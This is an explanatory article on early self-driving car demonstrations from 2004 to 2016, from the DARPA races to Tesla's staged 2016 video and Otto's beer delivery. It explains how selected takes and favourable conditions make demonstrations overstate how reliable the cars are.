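# Self-driving car demonstrations and the failed forecasts of full autonomy by 2020

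## What counts as a self-driving car, and what can a demonstration of one show?

A self-driving car is a car driven by software instead of a person. Between 2004 and 2016, engineers built cars that crossed desert race courses, navigated mock towns and covered long stretches of public road. Many firms and commentators concluded that driverless cars would be common by about 2018 to 2020, but people were still driving after those years had passed. The driverless cars in service in late 2026 are taxis confined to particular cities, a narrower use than the forecasters had in mind. The leading operator, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had reached 14 cities by September, as Compton reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026).

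Those forecasts are hard to judge partly because "self-driving" has meant several things. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, a roboticist's yearly review of forecasts first published in 2018, recalls that the phrase originally suggested a family car that would take its owners wherever they told it to go. Now it mostly suggests a taxi service. Some carmakers have also used it for systems that need a licensed driver's attention throughout. Waymo stopped using the word in January 2021 for that reason, arguing in *Why you'll hear us saying fully autonomous driving tech from now on* that loose use of the term could lead people to take their hands off the wheel when they should not. Waymo had a commercial interest in the distinction, which favored its own product, but the engineers who write the industry's vocabulary also advise against the word.

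### Who is driving?

Those engineers use numbered levels instead. The usual scheme comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from a worldwide engineering association. It divides driving into jobs such as steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling, but does not count choosing the destination. The level depends on who does each job, and on who takes over when the software fails or the car reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle.

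| Level | SAE name | Steering and speed | Watching and reacting | Backup | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Human and software | Human | Human | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Software | Human | Human | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Software | Software | Human, on request | Limited |
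| 4 | High driving automation | Software | Software | Software | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Software | Software | Software | Wherever a human could drive |

Most people now use "driver assistance" to mean Level 2, although SAE International keeps that name for Level 1. At Level 2, the software steers and sets the speed, but the human has to supervise the whole time because the system cannot recognise or respond to some events on the road. Someone who looks at a phone instead is still the driver, because the level depends on the role the manufacturer designed for the human, however badly the human performs it.

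At Level 4 nobody needs to watch the road, so anyone inside is a passenger and can sleep. The software must detect everything that matters, keep the car within the conditions its makers designed it for, and bring it to a safe stop when something breaks. SAE International gives the example of a car that develops a fault in a city centre, turns on its hazard lights, moves to the side of the road, parks and calls for help.

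Moving from Level 2 to Level 4 is closer to a change of job than the numbering suggests, because the system has to replace the driver instead of assisting one. Suppose a Level 2 system fails to react to a stopped lorry once a month. Its owner may still like it, because the owner brakes on those occasions. In a Level 4 car, the same failure would cause a crash. A company can therefore make its driver assistance smoother and more pleasant every year without getting much closer to removing the driver, and its progress towards that goal is hard to judge while the driver is there. SAE International warns against reading the levels as a ranking or as the order in which they will arrive. Level 3 is an awkward middle case in which the human may look away but must be ready to take over when the car signals, with at least several seconds' warning.

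Level 5 automation has no limits on place or weather except conditions that would also stop a typically skilled human driver, such as a white-out or a flooded road. Waymo's taxis are Level 4, and Božović, in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (2026), treats Level 5 as much harder to achieve.

### Where, and with whose help?

A vehicle's level alone is a poor guide to how hard its driving is. Level 4 vehicles have carried passengers around airports for decades, on fixed courses with barriers to keep everything else out. A city taxi is more impressive because of its operational design domain, the engineers' term for the places, speeds, weather and hours in which a system is designed to drive. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the example of a particular neighbourhood in good weather. Narrowing the domain makes Level 4 easier to reach, and in a simple enough place modest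 software is sufficient. But a small service area does not prove that the software couldn't handle a larger one, because firms also set these limits for business reasons such as revenue and risk, as SAE International notes.

Companies test self-driving cars with a safety driver before removing the human. The safety driver sits in the car, watches the road and takes over when the software makes a mistake. A disengagement occurs when the safety driver takes over, such as when the car approaches a double-parked van without slowing and the driver brakes. It also occurs when the software itself gives up control, for example because heavy rain has stopped a sensor from working.

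A car with a safety driver can look like one with Level 2 driver assistance, since in both a person sits at the wheel and supervises. SAE International classes them differently because the level reflects what the manufacturer intends the finished product to do. A Level 4 design stays Level 4 while a test driver supervises it, so a company can truthfully call a car Level 4 even if the car has never gone a mile without someone ready to take the wheel. Outsiders cannot check the label by trying the car, because no set of tests can conclusively establish a level. A film of a car crossing a city with no hands on the wheel could therefore show a car of any level from 2 to 5.

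Driverless operation means that nobody in the car is ready to take over, though people may still help from a distance. In SAE International's example of remote assistance, a car stops for an object in its lane that seems too big to drive over. A person elsewhere looks through the cameras, sees that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The software still does all the driving. If the remote person steered and braked, that would be remote driving, which SAE's standard does not classify as automation.

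Brooks is not content with that distinction. He complains that some technologies appear to run without people while companies keep quiet about the people who help run them, and he refuses to score such cases as a plain success. SAE International's definition seems the better guide to who is driving, but Brooks has a point about what the public thinks it has been given. He also has a point about money, because a taxi that needs a human's advice every few minutes saves little on wages. He expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether these services make a profit.

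### Three kinds of evidence

A demonstration is a drive staged or reported to show what a system can do, on a task chosen by its makers or the organisers. It can show that a car is able to do the task once. A single clean merge into motorway traffic, for example, disproves the claim that no computer could do it, and it was reasonable for people to be impressed by the early drives. But viewers can learn very little from one success about how often the system fails, and nothing about how earlier attempts went or how the car would handle the same street in the rain.

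A supervised test fleet can be judged by how often a human takes over from the software. Dividing the miles driven by the number of these disengagements gives a rate that the company can track from month to month. This rate is a less reliable measure of the software than it looks, because it also depends on the crew and the roads. A safety driver who brakes for a double-parked van never finds out whether the software would have braked half a second later, so a nervous crew will record more disengagements than a relaxed one with identical software. Quiet suburban roads yield better figures than a city centre at night. Some disengagements would have ended in a crash and most probably would not, but nobody learns which, because the safety driver steps in first.

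Only a driverless service shows what happens when nobody in the car can intervene. Mistakes then appear as crashes, cars stuck in the road or calls to remote assistants. The operator also doesn't hand-pick the journeys. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) used state regulators' data to report 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, and a failure rate for that month should count all of them, whether easy or difficult.

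A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows how much this kind of evidence can add. Waymo's software could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes a car sent a request for a human to confirm the choice. Brooks writes that the requests came faster than staff could answer them and that stationary taxis blocked junctions. If each car had carried a safety driver, the drivers would presumably have taken over and driven on, and the log would have recorded scattered disengagements. The backlog was a fault of the whole service, including its remote staff, and a supervised test would have been a poor way to find it.

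Evidence from a service shows how the cars perform in the operational design domain where they ran, but little about how they would perform in a snowier city. It also comes late, because a responsible company will not remove the safety driver until it believes the cars are good enough. People making forecasts for 2020 had to rely mostly on the other two kinds of evidence.

### How often do human drivers fail?

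Whether a self-driving car is "good enough" is usually judged by comparison with human driving. The latest full set of American figures is in *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Americans drove about 3.29 trillion miles in 2024. The figures in the last column below are calculated by simple division.

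| United States, 2024 | Number | Per 100 million miles | Miles for each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 39,254 | 1.19 | 84 million |
| People injured | 2.42 million | 74 | 1.36 million |
| Police-reported crashes | 6.18 million | 188 | 533,000 |

Deaths have fallen since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) projects 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, or one in about 91 million. NHTSA's press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026) gives a rate of 1.02 for January to June 2026. Comparing that with the full-year rate slightly overstates the decline, because the first half of the year usually has a lower rate than the second. The rate for the same months of 2025 was 1.05.

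The crash figure needs more care than the death figure because most crashes involve more than one vehicle and many never reach the police. A table from the National Safety Council, an American non-profit, lists about 10.9 million vehicles in the 6.18 million police-reported crashes, which works out at one such crash for every 300,000 miles that a vehicle travels. Including unreported crashes, the council estimates 13.1 million crashes involving 23.3 million vehicles, or one crash for every 141,000 miles or so that a vehicle travels. A taxi company that logs every scrape and compares the total with the 533,000-mile figure would therefore make its cars look less safe than they are.

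The average driver is also not a very demanding standard. Crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver accounted for 30% of traffic deaths in 2024, and crashes involving speeding for 29%, with some overlap between the two. A sober driver who keeps to the speed limit should do better than the figures in the table. Death rates also vary by place. The regulator's estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, so a service in one city should be compared with that city's rate, not the nation's.

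Even so, the average is hard to match. Somebody who drives 10,000 miles a year at these rates will be in a police-reported crash about once in 30 years, and it would take some 8,400 years of such driving to produce one death. Human drivers often drift, brake late and misjudge gaps, but usually they recover or somebody else makes room. A driverless car has to match the very low rate of mistakes that nobody corrects in time.

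A short drive reveals little about how often a self-driving car would crash without human intervention. Software that would crash once every 1,000 miles if nobody intervened would complete a ten-mile demonstration crash-free about 99 times in 100, even though its crash rate would be roughly 300 times that of the average American vehicle.

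## What did self-driving cars achieve between 2004 and 2015?

Computers had steered cars over long distances before 2004. In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, set out for San Diego in a Pontiac minivan called Navlab 5. A camera filmed the road, and their software located the centre of the lane from painted lines, road edges, ruts and the position of the car ahead. The software steered for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, or 98%, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). The researchers took the wheel when they met new tarmac without markings, low sun or awkward shadows. They also worked the throttle and brake themselves, according to Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*, so the 98% figure covers only steering.

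That November, VaMP, a car built by Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich, controlled its speed as well as its steering on a trip of about 1,000 miles to Odense in Denmark. It usually travelled at 50 to 80 mph and reached 112 mph on a clear stretch of autobahn. The longest stretch without an interruption was about 100 miles. According to Dyna-Vision's *A.3.8 Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, the safety driver triggered each of the more than 400 lane changes, because the cameras did not cover the road behind. At top speed the safety driver also had to watch for distant obstacles.

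Neither drive led to a self-driving car that anyone could buy. The carmaker Daimler lost interest in Dickmanns's work and cut the funding, according to Roos on the History website. Pomerleau and Jochem founded a company that turned their software into a device to warn commercial drivers when they drifted out of their lane. Both cars drove mostly on highways, and a human handled whatever the cameras could not. In the contests that revived the field nine years later, the cars drove with no human inside.

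### The desert races

The US Congress wanted a third of the military's ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, but existing research programmes seemed unlikely to achieve this. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) therefore offered prize money to anyone whose vehicle could complete a course by itself. This background comes from *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008), a paper on the car that won DARPA's third contest.

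| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | Mojave Desert, 142 miles | Mojave Desert, 132 miles | Closed air base, about 53 miles |
| Teams registered | 107 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles in the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Vehicles that finished | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Best result | 7.32 miles | 6 h 54 min | 4 h 10 min |
| First prize | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million | $2 million |

The first race, on 13 March 2004, was over within hours. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm got furthest before it left the track on a hairpin bend and got stuck on an embankment. Tom Strat of DARPA said afterwards that some vehicles had followed their satellite coordinates accurately but could not sense what was in front of them, while others had reacted to obstacles that did not exist. The press called the race a failure. Urmson, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic*, call it a technical success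 because the leading vehicles had kept up speeds nobody had demonstrated before. They were also from Carnegie Mellon, so they had a stake in that judgement, but the results of the next race support it. On 8 October 2005, all but one of the 23 starters went further than Sandstorm had, and five finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit.

Stanford University's car, Stanley, came first. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006), the winning team's paper, reports that two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file of 2,935 points marking the route, along with the width of the permitted corridor and the speed limits. So the software did not have to choose a route, but it did have to find the road surface and detect and avoid obstacles at speed.

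The cars also did not have to deal with traffic. They left at five-minute intervals, and when a faster car caught a slower one, officials stopped the slower car so that the faster one could drive around it. Nobody rode in the cars, and the teams could not intervene after the start.

### How Stanley found the road

Stanley was a diesel Volkswagen Touareg with five laser range finders and a colour camera on its roof. Satellite and motion sensors tracked the car's position and tilt. Each laser pointed forwards and down at a slightly different angle and measured distances along a line across the ground ahead. As the car moved, successive lines built up a three-dimensional picture of the terrain.

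The software divided this picture into a grid. It marked a square as an obstacle if two nearby laser points differed in height by more than a set amount, such as 15 centimetres, and as drivable if the lasers had measured it and found no such difference. It marked squares the lasers had not measured as unknown, and let the car drive over them so that it would not swerve around every puddle.

On its own, the height test worked badly. The lasers struck the ground up to 30 metres ahead, so an error of less than half a degree in the car's estimate of its tilt could make flat road look like a wall. In the team's reference data, the test classed 12.6% of the ground known to be drivable as an obstacle. Some of these false obstacles were large enough to force the car off the road.

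The team then noticed that two laser readings taken almost together had nearly the same tilt error, which cancelled out when the software compared them, but that the tilt estimate drifted between readings taken further apart. The engineers therefore treated each height difference as a noisy measurement, with a variance that grew in proportion to the time between the two readings. A sudden step in height between simultaneous readings was good evidence of a rock, but between readings a second apart it might only mean the car had pitched on a bump.

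They also used a human driver to help set the height threshold and the amount of drift. Someone drove the car over clear ground only, and the software labelled the squares under the wheels as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacles. Many of the side strips were actually flat and empty, but the rough labels were good enough. An automatic search then adjusted the settings to make the software's map match the labels as closely as possible. On separate test data, the share of drivable ground wrongly marked as an obstacle fell from 12.6% to 0.002%, while the share of off-road ground marked as an obstacle barely changed.

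The lasers detected obstacles only up to about 22 metres away, which was far enough for 25 mph, but the team estimated that the car needed to reach 35 mph to complete the course in time. The software therefore used a camera to find drivable ground further ahead. It took a patch of ground 10 to 20 metres away that the lasers had just found drivable, recorded its colours, and looked for similar colours beyond it. If the matching ground connected to the patch, the software classed it as drivable too, often out to 70 metres. It updated the colours continually, so it adapted in less than a second when the car left tarmac for grass.

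The engineers used the camera only to control Stanley's speed. They did not let the car steer by colour, because grass can be drivable without matching the road. When the camera showed no clear corridor for 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 mph and relied on the lasers. Stanley may still have won because of the camera. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without it the car would have finished in about 7 hours 5 minutes, almost exactly Sandstorm's time.

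Some of Stanley's success came from simpler ideas. Rocks, bushes and fence posts mostly stand beside desert roads, so the car avoided most of them by keeping to the middle, without detecting them. It also slowed down after hitting a rut and regained speed only gradually, on the assumption that more ruts would follow. The team set the limits for this rule by recording how a person drove over rough ground.

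### How reliable was it?

During development, a safety driver rode in Stanley, and the team measured the average distance between failures that required the driver to intervene. That distance rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005. Stanley drove the last 418 test miles before the qualifying rounds, including a single 200-mile run, without any such failure.

This was very rapid progress, but 418 miles without a failure are too few to establish a very low failure rate. By the usual statistical standard, they are compatible with a true average of one failure every 140 miles. A car that failed at that rate would complete a 132-mile course about two times in five. Stanley may well have been more reliable than that, but one race could not show whether it was.

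Stanley also had problems during its race. Its laser data stalled 17 times early on, for up to 1.1 seconds at a time, which put phantom obstacles on its map. Four of these stalls made the car swerve noticeably, and in one it ran briefly along the roadside bank, which happened to be drivable.

The hardest stretch, a mountain road called Beer Bottle Pass, gave better evidence that Stanley was using its sensors to steer and not just following a stored route. A bank of earth reached well into the corridor that DARPA had marked, and Stanley drove on average 66 centimetres to the right of the corridor's centre. The team suspects that a car following the coordinates blindly would not have got through.

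Sebastian Thrun, who led the team, said that "the impossible has been achieved" (Orenstein, 2005, *Computerized Car Is Champ*). The team was more restrained in its paper, noting that the race environment was static, that Stanley could not drive in traffic, and that its software could not tell tall grass from rocks.

### Among other cars in 2007

DARPA added traffic in its third contest, the Urban Challenge. On 3 November 2007, 11 robot cars shared the streets of the former George Air Force Base in Victorville, California, with each other and about 50 cars driven by people. The robot cars had to follow the state's traffic rules. According to a paper by Leonard and others from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) team, the immediate aim was a vehicle that could pass the California driving test.

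Twenty-four hours before the event, DARPA gave the teams a digital map showing lanes, junctions and parking spaces. On the day, it gave each team a list of checkpoints to visit. To reach them, a car had to choose its own route, keep in lane, take its turn at junctions, merge, park and pass stopped vehicles, at speeds of up to about 30 mph. Qualifying rounds had already reduced the 36 semi-finalists to 11. Many of the cars struggled most with a test in which they had to turn across dense moving traffic, judging the gaps between vehicles without waiting too long.

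Six cars finished the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge. Boss, built by Carnegie Mellon with General Motors and other firms, beat Stanford's Junior by 19 minutes, and Virginia Tech's Odin came third. Urmson and colleagues (2008) report that only these three completed the course without human intervention.

The robots raced "without human intervention", but a DARPA driver followed each one in a chase car and could pause it or shut it down by radio. Pauses evidently did not count as interventions, since officials paused Boss during the race. Officials paused cars for safety as well as convenience. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) describes how they paused the University of Central Florida's car just as the University of Pennsylvania's car was merging into the same lane, and then had to pause the second car to prevent a crash.

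Fletcher and colleagues list two collisions between robots and five close calls, all at low speed. (The Boss team's paper mentions only one collision.) Both collisions involved Talos, the MIT car. Talos's software sorted everything into static and moving obstacles, without trying to recognise vehicles. Stationary objects could appear to move as Talos passed them, so the engineers counted an object as moving only above 3 metres per second, about 7 mph. In the first collision, Caroline, a German entry, was moving forward more slowly than that. Talos's software classed it as stationary and kept adjusting the car's path to squeeze past, and the two cars touched.

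In the second collision, Talos hit Cornell University's Skynet. In a joint paper, the two teams again blamed the difficulty of detecting slow vehicles, along with a failure to anticipate what the other car would do. Both cars continued and finished.

Boss also had problems. During qualifying, its software mistook dust raised by its wheels for an obstacle, and the car spent about a minute turning its wheels back and forth before it moved on. In the final it twice made an unnecessary U-turn, which added two miles. It also misjudged the direction of an oncoming vehicle and swerved towards a concrete barrier. Officials happened to pause the race at that moment. When it restarted, the software calculated that the car was too close to the barrier to move safely, and Boss stayed almost still for about a minute. Then its estimate of its own position shifted by about two centimetres, the software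 found a clear path, and Boss drove on to win.

Boss's designers expected to miss some bugs, so they gave the car a series of fallback manoeuvres for when its first plan failed, starting with cautious ones and gradually accepting more risk. Boss used them 17 times in the final. The first fallback was enough in 14 of those cases, and a spectator would probably not have noticed anything wrong. The fallbacks made Boss a better competitor than its underlying error rate would suggest, but a car that tries increasingly risky manoeuvres to free itself would need much more care around the public.

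### What the 2007 course left out

The streets at Victorville had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Levinson, Askeland and colleagues (2011) add in the Stanford team's paper, *Towards Fully Autonomous Driving*, that the roads were wide, speeds stayed below 35 mph, and DARPA enforced only some of the traffic rules. Urmson and colleagues (2009) also mention that there were no hostile drivers or bumper-to-bumper traffic.

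These omissions affected the cars' design as well as the difficulty of the event. Boss's software identified a vehicle almost entirely by its position and whether it had recently moved, so it would wait behind a barrel in the road as long as it would behind a stopped car. This was acceptable on a course where almost everything that moved was a car. On an ordinary street, the software would also need to distinguish cyclists from pedestrians, which move differently.

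The winning team drove its car, Boss, more than 3,000 kilometres and checked it against a playbook of over 250 driving situations, from stopping at a stop sign to getting through a jammed junction. Urmson and colleagues (2008) thought this was adequate for the contest but probably not for a product, because it was too easy to build a car that passed the listed tests but failed in more varied conditions. They added some unscripted driving among other cars, but accepted that this could not guarantee correct behaviour either.

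Stanford spent the next three years working on some of the missing capabilities. Its engineers drove Junior for hundreds of miles in real conditions, in sun and rain, by day and night, always with a safety driver. They first recorded each street with lasers, which DARPA's rules had not allowed. The car then compared its sensor measurements with the recording, which fixed its position across the road to within 10 centimetres. New software classified pedestrians, cyclists and cars with about 98% accuracy, but only when it had correctly separated the object from its surroundings. The software could miss someone pressing the button at a crossing, a common situation, because the person could merge with the pole in the laser data.

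### Google's two tests

By then, Google had hired several veterans of the contests. Thrun started its self-driving project in 2009, and Chris Urmson, who had led Boss's development, joined and later ran it. According to InsideEVs, technology companies approached autonomy more as a software problem than as a driver-assistance feature. The Stanford team had already taken that view in 2005, after DARPA told competitors that an ordinary pickup truck could physically handle the desert course.

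Google's founders set the new team two targets. One was to drive 100,000 miles on public roads with a safety driver. The other was to complete ten routes in California, each about 100 miles long, without any intervention. The routes included city streets, highways and mountain roads. If the safety driver had to take the wheel, the team had to start that route again.

The cars had passed both tests by October 2010, when Google made the project public. Google reported more than 140,000 miles of automated driving with occasional human control, and 1,000 miles with none. Unlike at Victorville, the cars shared the road with the public, including pedestrians, and had to obey traffic lights. A trained driver sat at the wheel throughout, and a second employee monitored the software.

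Passing the first test took persistence and a fleet of cars, because the safety driver could take over as often as necessary. The second test measured peak performance. The team knew the routes in advance and could keep trying, so the number of clean runs meant little without the number of failed ones. A car that needed help once every 50 miles on average would still complete a 100-mile route without help about one time in seven, and its team could expect to finish all ten routes after roughly 75 attempts. Google's engineers were also fixing faults as they went, so the tests were a good way to find problems but a much weaker guide to how often the finished car would need its driver.

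### A ride with nobody at the wheel

On 20 October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through ordinary streets in Austin, Texas, in a small Google prototype that had no steering wheel or pedals. Google had given Mahan a ride in 2012 with company staff in the car, but this time there was no safety driver or police escort.

The Austin ride was driverless, unlike the other public-road drives described here. The task was easier in other ways, because the prototype had a top speed of about 25 mph and Google chose the city, the streets and the day. The trip showed that Google's engineers were confident enough to send a passenger out alone on that route, but a single successful drive reveals little about the failure rate.

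### The highway drives of 2015

Meanwhile, carmakers and their suppliers were demonstrating self-driving cars on highways. In January 2015, Audi sent a modified A7 about 550 miles from Silicon Valley to a technology show in Las Vegas. The car steered, kept its distance from other vehicles and changed lanes at up to 70 mph. Journalists took turns in the driver's seat with an Audi test driver beside them, and a human drove in towns.

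That spring, the parts supplier Delphi sent a car on a longer trip, 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York through 15 states in nine days. The vehicle was an Audi SQ5, as Jalopnik notes, but the project was unrelated to Audi's own drive. The car used software from a Carnegie Mellon spin-off. It did 99% of the driving, and the human took over when it left the highway for city streets, according to the *Wired* report quoted in Slashdot's *A Robo-Car Just Drove Across the Country*.

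Navlab 5 had steered itself for 98% of a similar crossing twenty years earlier, only one percentage point less than Delphi's car, but Delphi's car controlled speed as well as steering. Such percentages mean little by themselves. Nearly all the miles between San Francisco and New York are highway miles, so a human could drive every city street on the way and still cover only a tiny share of the total. The 34 or so miles that the person at the wheel drove were probably among the hardest of the trip.

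In October 2015 Tesla released Autopilot to Model S owners as a software update. On a well-marked highway it steered within the lane, adjusted its speed to the car in front, and changed lanes when the driver used the indicator. Autopilot was Level 2 driver assistance, which meant the driver had to keep watching the road. Tesla also told owners to keep their hands on the wheel.

By the end of 2015, a year before the best-known filmed and staged drives, engineers had shown that software could handle the core tasks of driving in conditions that they or contest organisers had chosen. It could find the road, keep to a lane, avoid obstacles, follow traffic rules and reach a destination. In 2004 no self-driving car had managed eight miles of desert track, so people were right to find this progress startling. However, except in the closed-course contests and on Mahan's ride, a person had always been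 ready at the controls.

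## What did viewers of the demonstrations not see?

In October 2016 two American companies published films of vehicles driving themselves on public roads. Tesla's film showed a car crossing part of Silicon Valley. Otto, a start-up that Uber had agreed to buy that August, showed a truck hauling beer through Colorado. The makers of such films choose the road, the weather, the hour and which attempt to publish, so an accurate film of one drive can still mislead viewers about the next.

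### Tesla's video

Tesla's film runs for nearly four minutes. A Model X drives along side streets and a highway and into a car park, while the man in the driver's seat doesn't touch the wheel. *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* (Jin, 2023), a Reuters report, quotes the caption, which describes the man as "only there for legal reasons" and ends with "The car is driving itself." Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted the film on Twitter as having "no human input at all". Musk had dictated the opening text, according to internal emails described in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023).

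Tesla published the film when it announced that its new cars would have the hardware for full self-driving. It presented the drive on its web page as an example of that hardware, so a buyer could easily have taken the film as a preview of the car on sale.

Nearly six years later, in July 2022, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, Ashok Elluswamy, described under oath how the company had made the demonstration video. He was testifying in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla had crashed in 2018. Elluswamy said the team had chosen the route beforehand, from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto, and that the car used a 3D map of it. Drivers had taken over during test runs. When the team tried to show the car parking itself with no driver, a test car hit a fence in Tesla's car park. The team also needed several takes to get a run without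 human intervention, according to Zeus News.

A 3D map can help a car work out where it is on the road, as Stanford's laser recordings had helped Junior, but only on streets that someone has mapped. Viewers could not tell from the film whether the car could handle an unmapped street, or that the man in the seat had more to do on other days.

The car probably did drive itself in the take that Tesla published, since nothing in the reported testimony suggests that anyone secretly steered. The caption's claim that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons is harder to defend, because drivers had taken control on the same project's test runs and the person might have needed to do the same.

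Elluswamy said that the film was meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could use in 2016. Asked whether it showed how Autopilot performed in production cars at the time, he answered, "It does not." Andrew McDevitt, the lawyer for Huang's widow, called it "obviously misleading" to show the film without a disclaimer. McDevitt's argument is more convincing, because Tesla could have stated the film's purpose in one more line of the caption. Carpenter (2023) points out in *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?* that neither Tesla nor Musk mentioned the failed runs in the film or in public comments. The New York Times, relying on anonymous sources, reported the mapping and the crash in 2021, about five years after the film came out.

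Even technology journalists drew strong conclusions from such films at the time. In November 2016, Tesla released a second one, in which the car slowed for a swerving cyclist and stopped for pedestrians on busier streets. Morris (2016), in *Watch a Tesla Drive Itself through Crowded Urban Streets* for Fortune, judged that it showed "at least level 4 autonomy" because the human did not have to do anything. He added that the film could not prove the system was ready for full-scale release. But the film showed only that the human did nothing on that drive, and a Level 4 car must be able to drive without human help on every trip within its limits.

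### The miles behind the film

Some of the missing information became public a few months later. Companies that test self-driving cars in California have to report their disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles every January. Tesla reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles for 2016, about one every 3 miles (Harris, *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*). All but a few happened in four cars over one long weekend in October.

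Harris suggested that Tesla might have been filming a promotional video that weekend. Electrek's *Tesla had 4 self-driving Model X prototypes last year* similarly cites a source familiar with the programme, who said the company had driven most of the miles to produce its demonstration videos. The report to the DMV therefore gives a rough idea of how often the car needed help while Tesla was trying to film it driving without any. Electrek counts 168 disengagements, which would be one every 3.3 miles.

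Tesla's rate of one disengagement every 3 miles in California is a poor guide to its software in general. The company did much of its testing outside the state or on private tracks. The American campaign group Consumer Watchdog reported that 96% of the miles were driven on three rainy days, and the cars might have done better in dry weather. Companies also count disengagements differently. Waymo's safety drivers took the wheel many thousands of times a year, but Waymo reported a case only if a later simulation indicated that the car would have done something unsafe. Comparing Tesla's rate with Waymo's could therefore exaggerate the gap between them, but even on its own, Tesla's rate is far from the impression the film gave.

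BloombergNEF, a research company, reports that Tesla also told the DMV there had been "no emergencies, accidents or collisions". That seems to conflict with the car hitting a fence, possibly because the car hit it on Tesla's own property and the filing covered driving on public roads.

### How repeated takes turn a poor car into a good film

A car that needs help every 3 miles on average can still produce a flawless film. If failures are independent and occur at the same average rate on every mile, a car that fails once every *m* miles on average has a chance of *e* raised to the power −*L*/*m* of driving *L* miles without a failure, where *e* is about 2.718. For a 12-mile route and an average of one failure every 3 miles, that chance is *e*⁻⁴, or 1.8%.

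So a single attempt would almost certainly fail. But the chance that all of 100 attempts fail is 0.9817 to the 100th power, or about 16%, which gives the team about an 84% chance of at least one clean run to publish.

| Average distance between failures | Clean 12-mile run on one try | At least one in 10 tries | At least one in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 miles | 1.8% | 17% | 84% |
| 12 miles | 37% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
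| 100 miles | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 miles | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A clean run would have been informative if the team had announced a single attempt in advance, because a car that fails every 1,000 miles is more than 50 times as likely to have a clean run as one that fails every 3 miles. When the team can pick the best of 100 attempts, both cars will probably produce a clean film, and a viewer who sees only the film has almost no way to tell them apart.

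A hundred attempts would also take only about 295 miles of driving if the crew abandoned each run at the first failure, because the average attempt would cover just under 3 miles. That total fits within the 550 miles Tesla reported. The accounts of Elluswamy's testimony don't include the number of takes, so this calculation is only an illustration.

Real failures are not independent. A car may misread the same junction every time, so 100 attempts could produce 100 failures. The engineers would soon notice and could correct the map, adjust the software for that junction or choose another street. Any of these changes would make a film with no failures much more likely, but might not improve the car's driving elsewhere.

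Failures also depend on driving conditions, so a company that can choose when to film needs far fewer takes. A car that fails on average every 2 miles in heavy traffic and every 6 miles on quiet mornings would average one failure every 3 miles if it drove equal distances in each. On a quiet morning, its chance of driving 12 miles without a failure would be 13.5%, more than seven times the figure in the table. With one attempt on each of ten quiet mornings, it would have a 77% chance of at least one run without a failure.

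### Otto's beer delivery

Otto carefully chose the hour of its demonstration. On 20 October 2016, its truck carried 51,744 cans of Budweiser just over 120 miles down Interstate 25 in Colorado, from Fort Collins through Denver to Colorado Springs. The brewer Anheuser-Busch (2016) and Otto jointly announced the trip as the world's first commercial shipment by self-driving truck. A professional driver monitored the system from the sleeper berth behind the seats, and the companies reported that he never had to intervene.

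Otto's software drove the truck only on the interstate. A human drove it from the depot to a weigh station in Fort Collins, according to Engadget's *Uber's self-driving truck company completes a 120-mile beer run*. The public broadcaster KQED quotes a Wired report that the Otto driver pressed a switch labelled "engage" after merging onto the interstate, at about 12:30 in the morning. Otto was open about this limit, describing the trip as "exit-to-exit without any human intervention", as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Uber's self-driving truck makes its first commercial delivery* (2016), though a hurried reader might overlook "exit-to-exit".

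Otto's engineers had spent two weeks studying and mapping the route to make sure the technology could handle it. They wanted clear weather and light early-morning traffic, and a police car accompanied the truck. Chiel's *An Uber self-driving truck just made its first delivery* quotes these details from a Bloomberg report. The companies' announcement omits them and mentions only the state of Colorado's support. AutoTrader.ca's *Otto and Budweiser Make First Self-Driving Beer Delivery* (2016) also reports the police escort, the mapping and the quiet hour, so news readers could learn of them within days. Someone who saw only the film would have watched the driver flip a switch, unbuckle his seat belt and leave his seat, as the Colorado radio station KUNC describes.

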